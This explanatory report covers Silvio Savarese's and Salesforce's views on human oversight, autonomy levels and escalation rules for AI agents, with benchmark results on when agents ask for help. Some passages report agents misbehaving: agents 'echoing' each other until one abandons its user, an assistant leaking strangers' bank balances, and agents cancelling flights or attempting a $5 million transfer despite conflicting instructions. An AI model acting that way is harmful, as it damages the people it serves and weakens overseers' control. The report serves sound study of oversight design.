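# Silvio Savarese on human oversight and levels of autonomy for AI agents

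## Who is Savarese, and does he propose a scale of autonomy?

Silvio Savarese is chief scientist and an executive vice president of Salesforce, a US software company that sells customer-management systems and, through its Agentforce platform, AI agents for businesses. According to his Salesforce biography, he was previously a tenured associate professor at Stanford University, where he directed the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, and his research ranges from computer vision and robotics to generative AI. On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed him to its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists him under Italy. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so he does not represent Salesforce on the panel. Salesforce has a large commercial interest in his subject,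 because businesses will only buy agents they trust. In Fortune's *Marc Benioff has declared a ‘hard pivot’ to autonomous AI agents*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) asked whether the chief executive's change of course would be enough for the company to thrive. Savarese's essays appear on the company's website and sometimes turn into sales material. *The A2A Semantic Layer* (2025), for example, ends by urging business leaders to choose their technology partners wisely.

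Much of Savarese's writing concerns autonomy, meaning how much an AI agent may do without a person's approval. An AI agent here is software built on a language model that takes actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. There is no sign that Savarese has published a numbered scale of autonomy. He has described three stages in the development of agents, which are easy to mistake for a scale of autonomy but are not one.

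### What he means by an agent

In *Toward Actionable Generative AI*, an early essay on the subject, Savarese defined agents as "software entities capable of performing tasks on their own" in the service of a goal. His example was a marketing request to email customers about a new chocolate, give the first 100 buyers free shipping, and make each message personal. A language model can write the email, but an agent would also fetch the product details, draw on customer data and work out what the limit of 100 buyers requires. According to a Computer Weekly report on an interview with him, Salesforce's researchers build such a system from a memory, a reasoning "brain", a user interface, and function calling, which lets the agent operate other software.

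*The Rise of Large Action Models Heralds the Next Wave* (2024) distinguishes AI assistants, which adapt to one person, from AI agents, which adapt to a team or a whole organisation. An assistant learns its user's habits, expectations and working rhythms over time. Because this information is sensitive, Savarese treats privacy as non-negotiable. An agent learns shared tools and workflows and passes on what it learns, so every other agent of the same type should improve at once. As an example, he imagined a salesperson with a month of back-to-back meetings, whose assistant follows each meeting, organises the notes and delegates bigger tasks to an agent.

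This distinction is about whom the software serves. Savarese wrote that both kinds can act "sometimes entirely on their own", and he set the same conditions for both: people decide how, when and why to deploy them, the human members of a team know that the software is there, and their managers stay in control. He has since used the terms loosely. In 2025 he wrote about customers whose "personal AI agent" bargains for them, which would be an assistant by his 2024 definition.

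### From "in the loop" to "at the helm"

When Savarese first wrote about agents, he used a phrase already common in the field, "human in the loop". It means that a person must approve or supply something before the agent's work goes ahead. He argued in *Toward Actionable Generative AI* that however independent agents became, their designers should "keep humans in the loop before critical actions are taken".

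By January 2025 he had changed the slogan to "human at the helm". In *The Agentic AI Era*, he credited the phrase to Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, and wrote that companies need to "move past the simple notion of 'human in the loop'". People at the helm direct agents and step in at chosen points, without approving every step. For Savarese, this involves guidelines and standard ways of communicating with agents across the organisation, and clear routes for agents to pass decisions to a person.

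Salesforce gave its reasons in an unsigned article, *How we're combining human and machine intelligence for the AI era*. Reviewing every AI output is sometimes unrealistic, so it moved the human effort to system-wide controls. A person can write and test one prompt, which then shapes a very large number of outputs. An audit trail can alert staff when users have given a tool's outputs a certain number of "thumbs down" ratings. Permission settings limit which data the AI can reach. These controls all scale well, but a routine mistake may reach a customer before any employee has seen it, a drawback the article does not dwell on.

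Savarese's position changed less than the two slogans suggest. His early essay required human approval only for critical actions, and it warned that an agent that consults its user too often is annoying and can cancel out its own benefits. In 2025 he still wanted human judgment at the centre of high-stakes decisions. His additions were mostly organisational. Someone has to decide in advance where people will step in, and the company has to build a way for them to do so.

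The older phrase is also still in use. Forward Future, a newsletter that interviewed him at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in 2025, put part of the conversation under a heading about why the human must stay in the loop. The heading is in the interviewer's words, and in the passages quoted directly, Savarese says that "the human becomes an orchestrator of those agents". Goldman was still contrasting the two phrases in September 2026, in CXOTalk's *Salesforce’s Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*.

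### Three stages of coordination

Savarese set out his three stages in *The Agentic AI Era* and named them after kinds of music.

At the "monophonic" stage, individual specialist agents do defined tasks. A retailer's agent, for example, monitors stock across several locations and predicts seasonal demand.

At the "polyphonic" stage, several specialist agents work together inside one company under an "orchestrator" agent. Savarese's example is a loyal customer who wants to exchange an off-season item for another size. One agent handles the enquiry, another checks stock for the item, a logistics agent works out shipping, and a billing agent reviews the account. The orchestrator combines their results into a reply, which goes to "the human at the helm to review, refine, and share".

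At the "ensemble" stage, which Savarese calls the ideal one, agents from different organisations deal with each other. For example, a customer's agent negotiates a car rental with the rental company's agents. The customer's agent tries to get the best price and value, while the company's agents try to sell extras without pushing so hard that they lose the deal to a competitor. In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Savarese estimated that such negotiations were a couple of years away. Salesforce was then still piloting agents that work together within a single organisation.

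Coordination widens at each stage, from one agent to a team and then to agents with different owners and competing interests. The freedom of each agent does not have to increase with it, and in Savarese's examples a single agent at the monophonic stage can have more freedom than a team at the polyphonic one. The size exchange takes five agents, but a person reads everything before it goes to the customer. One of his single-agent examples, a bank's agent that handles disputed transactions, looks for signs of fraud and automatically triggers security protocols, and he mentions no person approving that step.

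Savarese does not conclude that autonomy grows across the stages, though they could still be read as implying some growth. Agents that bargain with another company's agents have to make concessions and judge offers faster than a supervisor could follow line by line. Savarese does not say who approves the final rental agreement.

His later work does not include a scale either. In the 2025 Forward Future interview, he discusses agents that manage other agents while people give high-level direction, but he describes no levels. A scale would most likely appear in *The New AI Trust Architecture*, a 2026 essay adapted from an article that Savarese wrote for Fortune with a chief legal officer. It consists of five requirements for agents that negotiate between companies, two of which address autonomy. One compares agents to surgeons, who have wide latitude within professional boundaries and do not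 follow a script for every patient. The other covers escalation, when an agent stops to pass a decision to a person, and gives options for when this should happen. Both suggest that he may not have needed a scale because he ties an agent's freedom to the decision at hand, so the same agent can be free to settle one matter and required to ask about the next.

### How his examples fit a real scale of autonomy

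For comparison, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) does propose a numbered scale. The three University of Washington researchers wrote the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent with a simple, well-defined job can have a lot.

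Feng and colleagues name their five levels for the role left to the user. To show that the level can change while the technology stays the same, they keep the agent, its tools and the request constant in an example where the agent helps with a research report on generative AI in the United States.

At level 1, the user is an **operator** who plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a document, but carries out a task only when the user requests or approves it. At level 2, the user is a **collaborator** who divides the tasks with the agent and works in parallel with it. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. At level 3, the user is a **consultant** who gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control or edit freely.

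As an **approver** (level 4), the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The agent displays its plan for the report without waiting for comments. As an **observer** (level 5), the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent makes every decision and delivers the finished report.

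Savarese has not placed his examples on this scale. The placements below are an interpretation based on what the person does in each example.

| Savarese's example | What the person does | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| A product manager builds a prototype in dialogue with an agent | Rejects versions and asks for changes | Collaborator |
| An agent drafts a follow-up email after an insurance salesperson's client call | Confirms and proofreads | Approver |
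| An agent searches for a used car and contacts sellers | Gives final approval | Approver |
| A team of agents prepares a size exchange | Reviews, edits and sends the reply | Approver, with a collaborator's power to edit |
| A bank's agent responds to a disputed transaction | Not mentioned | Approver or observer |
| Two sides' agents negotiate a car rental | Not mentioned | Unclear |

Most of the examples that include a person place them in or near the approver role. So does Savarese's general position, in which agents handle routine work and bring consequential decisions to a person. Feng and colleagues consider this level suitable for work with many low-stakes decisions, but they warn that users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever they are shown, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

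The size exchange fits less neatly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, but the person who checks the reply works for the retailer. Savarese's "human at the helm" is usually an employee who supervises agents on a company's behalf, and a scale built around the user has no separate place for that person. A company could give its customers almost no say over an agent while its staff approved every message, or the other way round.

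The two approaches agree that autonomy is a design decision. In *The New AI Trust Architecture*, Savarese describes the points at which an agent escalates as "strategic design choices". Feng and colleagues similarly claim that developers choose autonomy rather than simply inheriting it from a more capable model.

### Salesforce's own scales

Salesforce publishes two numbered scales for agents, but Savarese's name is not on either, and neither measures quite the same thing as Feng and colleagues' levels.

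Shibani Ahuja, Salesforce's senior vice president of enterprise IT strategy, presented the company's Agentic Maturity Model, which The Letter Two (2025) covered in April. The model begins at Level 0, with chatbots and "copilots" that follow fixed rules, such as a bot for password resets. Level 1 agents retrieve information and recommend what to do. Level 2 agents carry out simple tasks within one domain, such as scheduling meetings and sending the follow-up emails. At Level 3, an agent runs workflows across several domains, and at Level 4, many agents from different systems work together, for instance to process orders and manage inventory.

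Autonomy increases from Level 1 to Level 2, because the agent goes from recommending actions to taking them. After that, the levels differ mainly in how many systems and agents are connected, much like Savarese's stages. Salesforce's advice for reaching the top level includes adding layers of human and AI supervision according to risk, so a company could move up the levels while supervising its agents more closely.

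The other scale comes from a technical guide for people who build agents on Agentforce. In it, the product managers Olfa Kharrat and Reinier van Leuken now define six levels of "agentic control". Salesforce has also called them levels of determinism, meaning how consistently the same input leads to the same result. This scale runs in the opposite direction, from the most freedom to the least. At level 1, the agent chooses its actions based on short descriptions and the conversation so far. The builder then adds written instructions (level 2), verified data sources (level 3), stored variables such as order details (level 4) and fixed software procedures (level 5). At level 6, the builder hard-codes parts of the agent's reasoning, such as an identity check that it must complete whatever the customer types.

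Predictability of this kind is different from human oversight. An agent at level 6 might run all night without anyone watching, while one at level 1 might need a person's approval for every message. A company may use more of one to make up for less of the other. Louise Barrere of the consultancy Accenture, quoted in Salesforce's *How Much Free Will Should Your AI Agents Have?* (2025), would want more deterministic behaviour in an agent with no human in the loop. In the same article, Rob Katz, who co-leads Salesforce's responsible AI team, says the company hardwires certain protections, such as blocking offensive language, but lets customers decide which jobs to give an agent, how much it may improvise, and when it should turn to a person.

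## When should an agent act alone, and when should it ask a person?

Since 2023, Savarese has wanted agents to bring consequential decisions to a person, but he did not list which kinds he meant until more than two years later. Over that period, he came to put less weight on how unsure the agent is and more on how serious a mistake would be.

### How the rule developed

Savarese discussed when an agent should ask for help in his essay *Toward Actionable Generative AI* (dated 27 June 2023 in Salesforce AI Research's blog listing). He weighed the annoyance of an agent that asks too often against the damage one could do by asking too rarely, such as deleting an important email or requesting an unwanted loan from the user's bank. He gave no test for finding the right balance and wrote only that an agent would need "good instincts", like a good personal assistant.

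In Savarese's car-buying example, the user wants a sedan for no more than $28,000. The agent contacts sellers and might also tell the user's bank to draft a loan. The user comes in only after that, to give final approval as the decision gets close. This may not contradict his warning about unwanted loans, since a drafted loan still has to be signed. But he did not explain which steps toward a purchase count as the "critical actions" that need a person.

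Savarese listed when agents should act alone among the open questions in *The Rise of Large Action Models*, which Morrison's *Large action models and the promise of true agency* dates to September 2024. He asked how people could calibrate agents' tolerance for risk and their handling of conflicting goals, such as saving time and saving money. He also mentioned confidence scores, which indicate how far to trust a model's outputs, but he presented them as a remedy for invented answers and did not connect them to when an agent should ask a person.

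Savarese gives two rules in *The Agentic AI Era* (January 2025). The first, from his discussion of trust, is that agents should flag uncertainty and come to a person instead of guessing. The second, from his discussion of accountability, draws the line between routine and high-stakes work. He does not say what should happen when an agent is confident about a high-stakes matter or unsure about a trivial one.

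Later in 2025, Savarese mentioned a specific sum in *Taming the ‘Agentic Wild West’*, his Salesforce essay on common technical standards for agents. He imagined one agent telling another that it can handle bulk discounts but that orders above $50,000 need a person. The figure was only an illustration, and he does not appear to have recommended an actual limit anywhere.

Savarese ranked the two rules in *The A2A Semantic Layer*. He wrote that escalation must happen when it truly matters, "not just when agents feel uncertain". Thresholds should depend on the consequences, he argued, so that matters of regulatory compliance, contractual commitments or significant financial exposure go to a person automatically. *The 19th century banking problem that AI hasn't solved yet* is a Fortune article by Savarese and Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer (2026). It gives the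 same three categories as examples, but narrows one to "major" contractual commitments.

### Doubt and consequence

The rule therefore has two possible triggers. A doubt trigger stops the agent when it may be wrong, and a consequence trigger stops it when a mistake would have serious consequences, however sure the agent is.

| | Little at stake | A lot at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is confident** | Both triggers let it act | Doubt lets it act, consequence makes it ask |
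| **Agent is unsure** | Doubt makes it ask, consequence lets it act | Both triggers make it ask |

In his later writing, Savarese clearly gives the consequences of a decision more weight than the agent's confidence when the two conflict. An agent must bring a major contract to a person even if it is confident, and it should not interrupt anyone over a trivial matter just because it is unsure.

But Savarese still thinks doubt can be a reason to ask a person. In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, he warned that agents that fail to escalate when "genuinely stuck" can cause costly mistakes or long deadlocks. Forward Future's *The Orchestration Era* paraphrases him as wanting human judgment when an agent lacks information or faces an ambiguous situation. In *Simulating lousy conversations*, a December 2025 interview with Stack Overflow, he described a pilot with the hospital system UCSF Health in which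 agents that do not know the answer to a billing question bring in a person. He probably means that an agent should always ask when the consequences are serious, but should ask out of doubt only when it cannot sensibly continue.

The two triggers may also call for different people. An agent with doubts needs someone who knows the answer, while an agent about to make a large commitment needs someone with the authority to approve it. Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Smart — Knowing When To Step Aside Makes Them Smarter*, which is not by Savarese, gives an example of the first case. When a customer asks about the tax implications of withdrawing money from a retirement account, the agent recognises that the question is beyond its "complexity threshold" and passes the customer to a financial adviser. If the agent is unsure only about what the customer means, it asks the customer to confirm, without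 involving an employee.

Some failures would set off neither trigger. Savarese's team studies "echoing", in which two agents trained to be agreeable keep agreeing with each other until one abandons its user's interests. In his example, a customer's agent sets out to return a pair of shoes for a full refund but ends up agreeing that the customer should keep them and still pay a 25% restocking fee. The agent never shows doubt, and the sum is too small to set off a consequence trigger. Savarese and Niles call this "a comedy, at best" with shoes, but a crisis in healthcare billing or supply contracts.

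### A worked example

Savarese gives no formula for weighing doubt against consequence. The formula and figures below are an illustration added here, not his.

Suppose that an agent makes a mistake with probability *p*, that a mistake costs *L* dollars, and that it costs *c* dollars for a person to review the decision. Suppose also that the review catches every mistake. Acting alone then costs *p* × *L* on average, while asking always costs *c*. The agent should escalate when:

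*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent makes mistakes 2% of the time, each mistake loses the whole amount, and a review costs $5. The agent should issue a $50 refund on its own, since the expected loss is only $1, but it should ask before making a $20,000 commitment, which has an expected loss of $400. The break-even point is $250, where the expected loss equals the cost of the review.

This calculation depends on knowing the error rate. Suppose an agent faces a $500 decision and estimates its error rate at 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%. It calculates an expected loss of $2.50, which is less than the $5 cost of a review, so it acts alone. The true expected loss is $25, five times the cost of asking. With the same estimate, the agent would act alone on any decision up to $1,000, when it should ask about any decision above $100.

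A fixed limit on consequence protects against this because it applies however confident the agent is. If the company sends every decision above $250 to a person, someone will review the $500 decision. That protection is a strong argument for Savarese's move towards using consequence to decide when an agent should ask, since researchers are still working out how well agents can judge their own uncertainty.

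The drawback is that people will review some decisions that did not need it. If the agent's estimate of 0.5% was right, the company spends $5 per review to prevent an expected loss of $2.50, wasting $2,500 over 1,000 decisions. If the true rate was 5%, the same 1,000 reviews save a net $20,000. If these are the only two possibilities, the limit is worth having when the chance that the agent is overconfident is more than about 11%.

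Decisions below a fixed limit get no review, even when they should. At a true error rate of 5%, a $200 decision deserves a review, but under a $250 limit the agent would make it alone. Someone also has to define what counts as one decision, because a buyer could split a $60,000 order into two $30,000 orders and stay under the limit in Savarese's example. He wants agents to tell each other about such limits, which would help honest counterparts plan but would also show dishonest ones how much they can get without human review.

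Real reviewers also miss mistakes. If a reviewer catches only half of them, a review is worth half as much, and the break-even point in the first example rises from $250 to $500. Setting the limit very low could make reviewers miss more, because they would receive many more requests, most of them harmless, and might start approving them without reading. Feng and colleagues describe this risk for their approver role.

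Savarese and Niles also describe a "wriggling problem", in which the same negotiation, run twice, may end differently. They raise it as a problem for auditing, but it matters for escalation too. If a language model is used to decide whether a case is serious enough for a person, the agent may escalate the case on one run and settle it alone on the next. A dollar limit written into ordinary software produces the same result every time.

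### When a person should step in

Once a company has decided that a matter needs a person, it still has to choose when to involve them. In Fortune, Savarese and Niles suggested doing so during the negotiation, at final approval, or afterwards in periodic audits. *The New AI Trust Architecture*, the Salesforce post adapted from their article, adds a fourth option, before the agent walks away from a deal.

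An updated version of the car purchase helps show the difference. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an article Savarese co-signed, describes a hypothetical personal assistant that looks for a reliable sedan under $35,000 and talks to the sales agents of three dealerships. Suppose the buyer wants some say in how this goes.

The assistant could check in with the buyer during the negotiation, for example when a dealer offers a longer warranty for a higher price. The buyer can still change priorities then, but the dealer's agent has to wait, and frequent check-ins bring back the interruptions that Savarese wants to avoid. If the assistant waits until final approval, it interrupts the buyer only once, and nothing is binding beforehand. But by then it has made its concessions, and a buyer who dislikes one may have to reopen the whole deal.

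Asking before walking away also protects the buyer from losing an acceptable deal. The assistant might break off talks because no dealer will go below $35,500, when the buyer would have paid the extra $500. A final-approval step would not catch this because there would be no deal to approve. Savarese says in Fortune that a failed negotiation can lose a deal, create financial exposure or lead to legal liability. He and Niles also mention an agent that damages a company's relationship with a lender by pushing too hard on price when negotiating credit.

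Savarese and Niles ask whether review can sometimes wait until after an agreement is binding, though an audit at that point comes too late to change the purchase. Waiting makes the most sense for large numbers of small, similar decisions, since a person who checks a sample may find a repeated mistake that no dollar limit would have caught. An audit alone seems unlikely to satisfy their demand that high-stakes decisions go to a person automatically.

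According to the Salesforce post, when a person should step in depends on the domain, the risk and the relationship at stake. A company could also combine audits for small purchases with final approval for large ones.

### Boundaries in place of scripts

Between these moments, the agent acts alone. Savarese and Niles argue that instructions like "if scenario X, then response Y" worked for older automation but fail for agents in complex business settings. They prefer to set boundaries, as in their comparison with surgeons.

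Niles bases this on a legal distinction between rules and standards. "Do not disclose customer data" is a rule, and an agent can follow it. Deciding when to concede, or when strategic positioning becomes manipulation, involves standards, which need interpretation. Savarese and Niles therefore want companies to evaluate how an agent reached a decision as well as what it decided.

Savarese and Niles advise business leaders to decide which boundaries are non-negotiable and, separately, when human review becomes mandatory (the escalation threshold). An agent should never cross a non-negotiable boundary, but it can go past the escalation threshold if a person agrees.

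In the interview with Stack Overflow, Savarese named two ways to enforce boundaries. One is a judge model, a second AI model that checks what the agent does. A judge trained to detect sentiment could notice, for instance, that an agent had started cursing back at a rude caller. The other is determinism, in the form of fixed rules, which he said Salesforce was using in its new release of Agentforce.

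Fixed rules and judge models partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A fixed rule can reliably block a discount above 20%, but it cannot determine whether a supplier's deadline is real. A judge model can assess the deadline, though it may get the answer wrong. In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Savarese wanted protections that run during negotiations and catch tricks such as false urgency or friendly questions designed to extract confidential information. He acknowledged that combining fixed safety rules with an agent's less predictable reasoning is a challenge, and wrote that Salesforce was already working on it for conversations between agents and people.

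Boundaries matter most where nobody would think to require approval. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) presents A2X Guard, Salesforce's system for securing conversations between agents. It opens with an incident from testing in which an assistant called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing. No one would send such a chat to a supervisor for approval, so only a check on the agent's output could have stopped the leak.

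Savarese has been cautious about letting agents spend money within such boundaries. When Workday, a business software company, asked whether agents should make purchases on their own, he replied, "We are still at the beginning of this process".

### What a handoff should carry

An escalation is only useful if the person who receives it can act on it. Savarese called for "sophisticated handoff protocols" in January 2025, and he told Stack Overflow that when a customer needs a person, the transfer should keep all the context already collected.

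Salesforce's article on handoffs contrasts Agentforce with older chatbots, which often made customers repeat themselves or sent them to an employee with the wrong expertise. With Agentforce, the employee works in the same support console as the agent and can see everything the customer has already shared. The system assesses the intent, urgency and complexity of a request before choosing whom to send it to. Bernard Slowey, a Salesforce senior vice president, adds two reasons for a handoff that apply regardless of how uncertain the agent is or how serious the consequences are. The agent offers to connect the customer to a person if it has not resolved the problem after a certain time, and it lets customers who want a person immediately reach one.

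These arrangements suit a conversation that an employee takes over, but an employee approving a negotiated deal has to judge work the agent has already done. For these approvals, Savarese proposes structured logs of the concessions and trade-offs the agents considered and the information they shared or withheld. A person would verify proposals generated from the logs before anything takes effect.

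An approver would need a short summary of the commitment the agent proposes, why it needs a person's approval, and the main alternatives, with the full log available on request. The log alone would not be enough, because Savarese expects complex negotiations to involve thousands of small decisions. He does not say what the summary should contain.

### When two opposed agents are both stuck

In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Savarese calls escalation by a single unsure agent "a solved problem". This is optimistic, since he had written earlier that year that his team was still exploring how to train agents to flag uncertainty. He thinks the harder case is when two agents with competing interests both lack the information to continue.

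He proposes that the agents recognise this together and send a single request that presents every party's perspective. He compares this to an emergency room, where doctors who agree that a case exceeds their expertise bring in the right specialists and give them the patient's complete history.

In another of the essay's examples, one company's agent uses "firm price" to mean a final price, while the other company's agent takes it as an opening bid. If each side escalated separately, two employees might each hear that the other side was being unreasonable. A joint request could show both employees that the agents were using the term differently.

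But the doctors in his comparison all want the patient to recover, while a buyer and a seller want different prices. A complete history in the request could reveal the highest price the buyer would accept, so each agent would have to leave things out. An agent might also claim to be stuck to pressure the other side. Savarese does not say how to prevent this, or who would receive the request when no one person has authority over both companies. The proposal also relies on both agents noticing that something is wrong, which two agents echoing each other would not do.

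### What the rule leaves open

Apart from the illustrative $50,000, Savarese attaches no numbers to the rule. He does not say how large a contract must be to count as "major", or what makes financial exposure "significant". This is reasonable, since a sum that is routine for a multinational could ruin a small shop. But it means two companies could follow his rule and still give their agents very different amounts of freedom.

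Savarese and Niles leave the choice of threshold to business leaders and call such choices strategic decisions, "not technical specifications". They do not say which leader should choose, or whether the employees who will do the reviewing should have a say. A consumer's personal agent may have no such leader. The consumer or the company that built the agent could set the threshold, and the consumer may never have looked at the settings.

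It is also unclear whose losses count. Contractual commitments and financial exposure are mainly risks to the company that runs the agent. Regulatory compliance protects other people only as far as the law does. Savarese and Niles recognise harm to others in healthcare, where they write that escalation protocols are "not optional" when lives are at stake. But they give no general way to weigh such harm.

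The worked example has the same gap, because its result depends on who bears the loss *L*. If an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a $300 claim, the insurer may lose nothing and could save money. The agent therefore never needs to ask if the calculation counts only the insurer's losses. Including the patient's $300 loss at the same 2% error rate makes the expected loss $6, so the claim should go to a person.

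## Can agents learn when they need help?

Savarese expects agents to do more work alone as they learn from the people they ask for help. A company would test its agents in simulation, have them ask an expert when they do not know an answer, keep what the expert teaches them, and then let them handle a wider range of cases. This works only if an agent can tell when it does not know something. Recent models are much better at this in some settings, but they still fail to detect some errors.

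### Practice in simulation

Savarese wants to use simulation because large language models (LLMs) are inconsistent. "Currently, LLM intelligence is jagged," he said at a media roundtable that Cybersecurity Dive covered. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* illustrates this with a riddle. A leading model correctly answered "in the dictionary" when asked where Christmas comes before Thanksgiving. It gave the same answer when asked where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, which is wrong because T comes after C.

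eVerse is Salesforce's simulation environment for training agents. It starts by creating an artificial business with realistic customer records and workflows, as in *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a set of simulated sales and service tasks from Salesforce AI Research. It then tests agents in this business, including on synthetic phone calls with background noise, varied accents and poor connections. Savarese told Stack Overflow that his team measures whether the agent took the correct action and whether the simulated customer was satisfied. Human annotators also check the responses in some critical scenarios. The last step is reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for better responses, with experts providing feedback. Salesforce reports that this raised success on "enterprise tasks" from 19% to 88%, but does not say which tasks these were.

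In the same interview, Savarese said that simulations will stop being useful once they have covered all possible corner cases. But he also said that edge cases are not finite, because customers, regulations and business rules keep changing. The second claim seems more realistic, and it means that agents will always meet some cases they have not practised.

### The UCSF Health pilot

Savarese's main example of an agent learning from experts is the billing pilot at UCSF Health. Answering a billing question can require several computer systems, and often only experienced employees know how to find the information. When the agent gets stuck, an expert steps in and also teaches it how to handle the situation. A "Learning Engine" then retains the lesson and applies it more generally.

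Savarese said the pilot had raised coverage, the share of enquiries that AI can handle, from 60–70% to 84–88%. People would therefore handle 12 to 16 of every 100 enquiries instead of 30 to 40.

However, the starting figure comes from what Savarese called "industry data" on how many calls to healthcare contact centres are routine, not from the pilot. Nobody appears to have measured what UCSF Health's agent could do before the training, so the figures are not a true before-and-after comparison. Salesforce was more cautious in its November 2025 announcement of eVerse than Savarese was in the interview, giving coverage of "up to 88%" and attributing it to preliminary evaluations. Neither account gives the number of calls evaluated.

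Coverage is also different from accuracy. Suppose an agent handles 65 of every 100 calls and gets 1% of them wrong. After training, it handles 86 but gets 3% wrong, because the added cases are harder. Wrong answers then rise from about 0.7 to 2.6 per 100 calls, even though coverage has improved. To judge the pilot, a hospital would need to know how often the agent was wrong on the calls it kept, and how many of the calls it passed on really needed a person.

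Learning from requests for help also fails when the agent confidently gives a wrong answer, because no expert steps in to correct it. The call may still count as covered. Simulated tests could catch some of these mistakes if someone has thought to include the case. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework in which agents earn more autonomy when people rarely correct them, acknowledges a similar risk. A low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent, or only that its reviewers have become complacent.

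### Is asking for help "a solved problem"?

For an AI agent, knowing when to ask for help is harder than asking. Several coding agents have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, and a customer-service agent can transfer a call, so Savarese was partly right to call a single agent's escalation "a solved problem" in his Salesforce essay.

His own research group treated that part as unsolved. A few months after the essay, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) wrote in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that existing calibration methods do not work for agents. Calibration is the match between how sure an agent is and how often it is right. Those methods were designed for single answers, whereas an agent's errors can build up over many steps. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time. Zhang and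 colleagues collect signs of confidence from the agent's whole run and use them to train a separate, simple model that estimates how far to trust the result.

Salesforce's agents also had many occasions to ask for help. In *CRMArena-Pro*, leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange, but on only 35% of those that took several. These figures do not show whether the agents could have recognised that they were failing.

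Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this more directly. The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of essential information in each. In one task, for instance, the agent had to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without a definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only if a question targeted a real gap. Without asking, models could pass at most 5% of the tasks.

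Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to decide whether to ask for help. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 86% to 5% on the database tasks, mostly because it rarely asked.

These results are from April 2026, and newer models do far better. In early December, Meta's Muse Wonder led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks passed. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 originally scored 24 on both kinds of task combined and now scores 38. But the leading score is still about twice Opus 4.6's current score. The best agents now fail about one task in five, and some of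 those failures may be ordinary programming mistakes.

The original study also supports Savarese's view that agents can learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with rewards for asking relevant questions and finding the gaps. The model got better at asking questions and at solving tasks, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other.

Whether an agent asks for help also depends on the software and instructions around the model. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found this with several commercial coding agents in *HiL-Dynamics*. Strongly worded instructions that it must ask or fail the task raised the pass rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. The best tuning raised that of Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code tended to infer missing information from the existing code, and it improved more when the instructions forbade this. A company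 that changes its model or supplier would therefore need to test its escalation instructions again.

### Judging its own chances

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices missing information. But an agent can have all the information it will get and still be unsure of its decision. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies this case using the trade-off from the previous section's worked example, between the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. For example, if a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% likely to be right.

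DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Without stated costs, the models escalated at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time even when its predictions were 91% accurate, while the larger GPT-5-mini did so only when accuracy fell to about 53%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

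A company that checks only averages can miss this problem. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through the calculation. It made almost no errors when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up an accuracy figure, and its score fell to about 84%. Applying an escalation rule therefore seems easier to teach than estimating the error rate the rule needs, which is another reason for the fixed limits Savarese prefers.

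### Stopping before the damage

An agent also has to stop in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair contained a reason not to go ahead, such as conflicting evidence or a failed tool. An agent scored only if it refused that task, or asked for clarification, and completed the other, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

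The best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, so the score probably understates what agents can do now. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act, but on only 59% of those where they should hold back. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only required a report.

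Savarese's rule depends on agents treating serious actions differently. If a model does not become more careful on its own when an action has lasting effects, the company has to enforce the threshold with software that blocks the action until a person approves it. In the study, for example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

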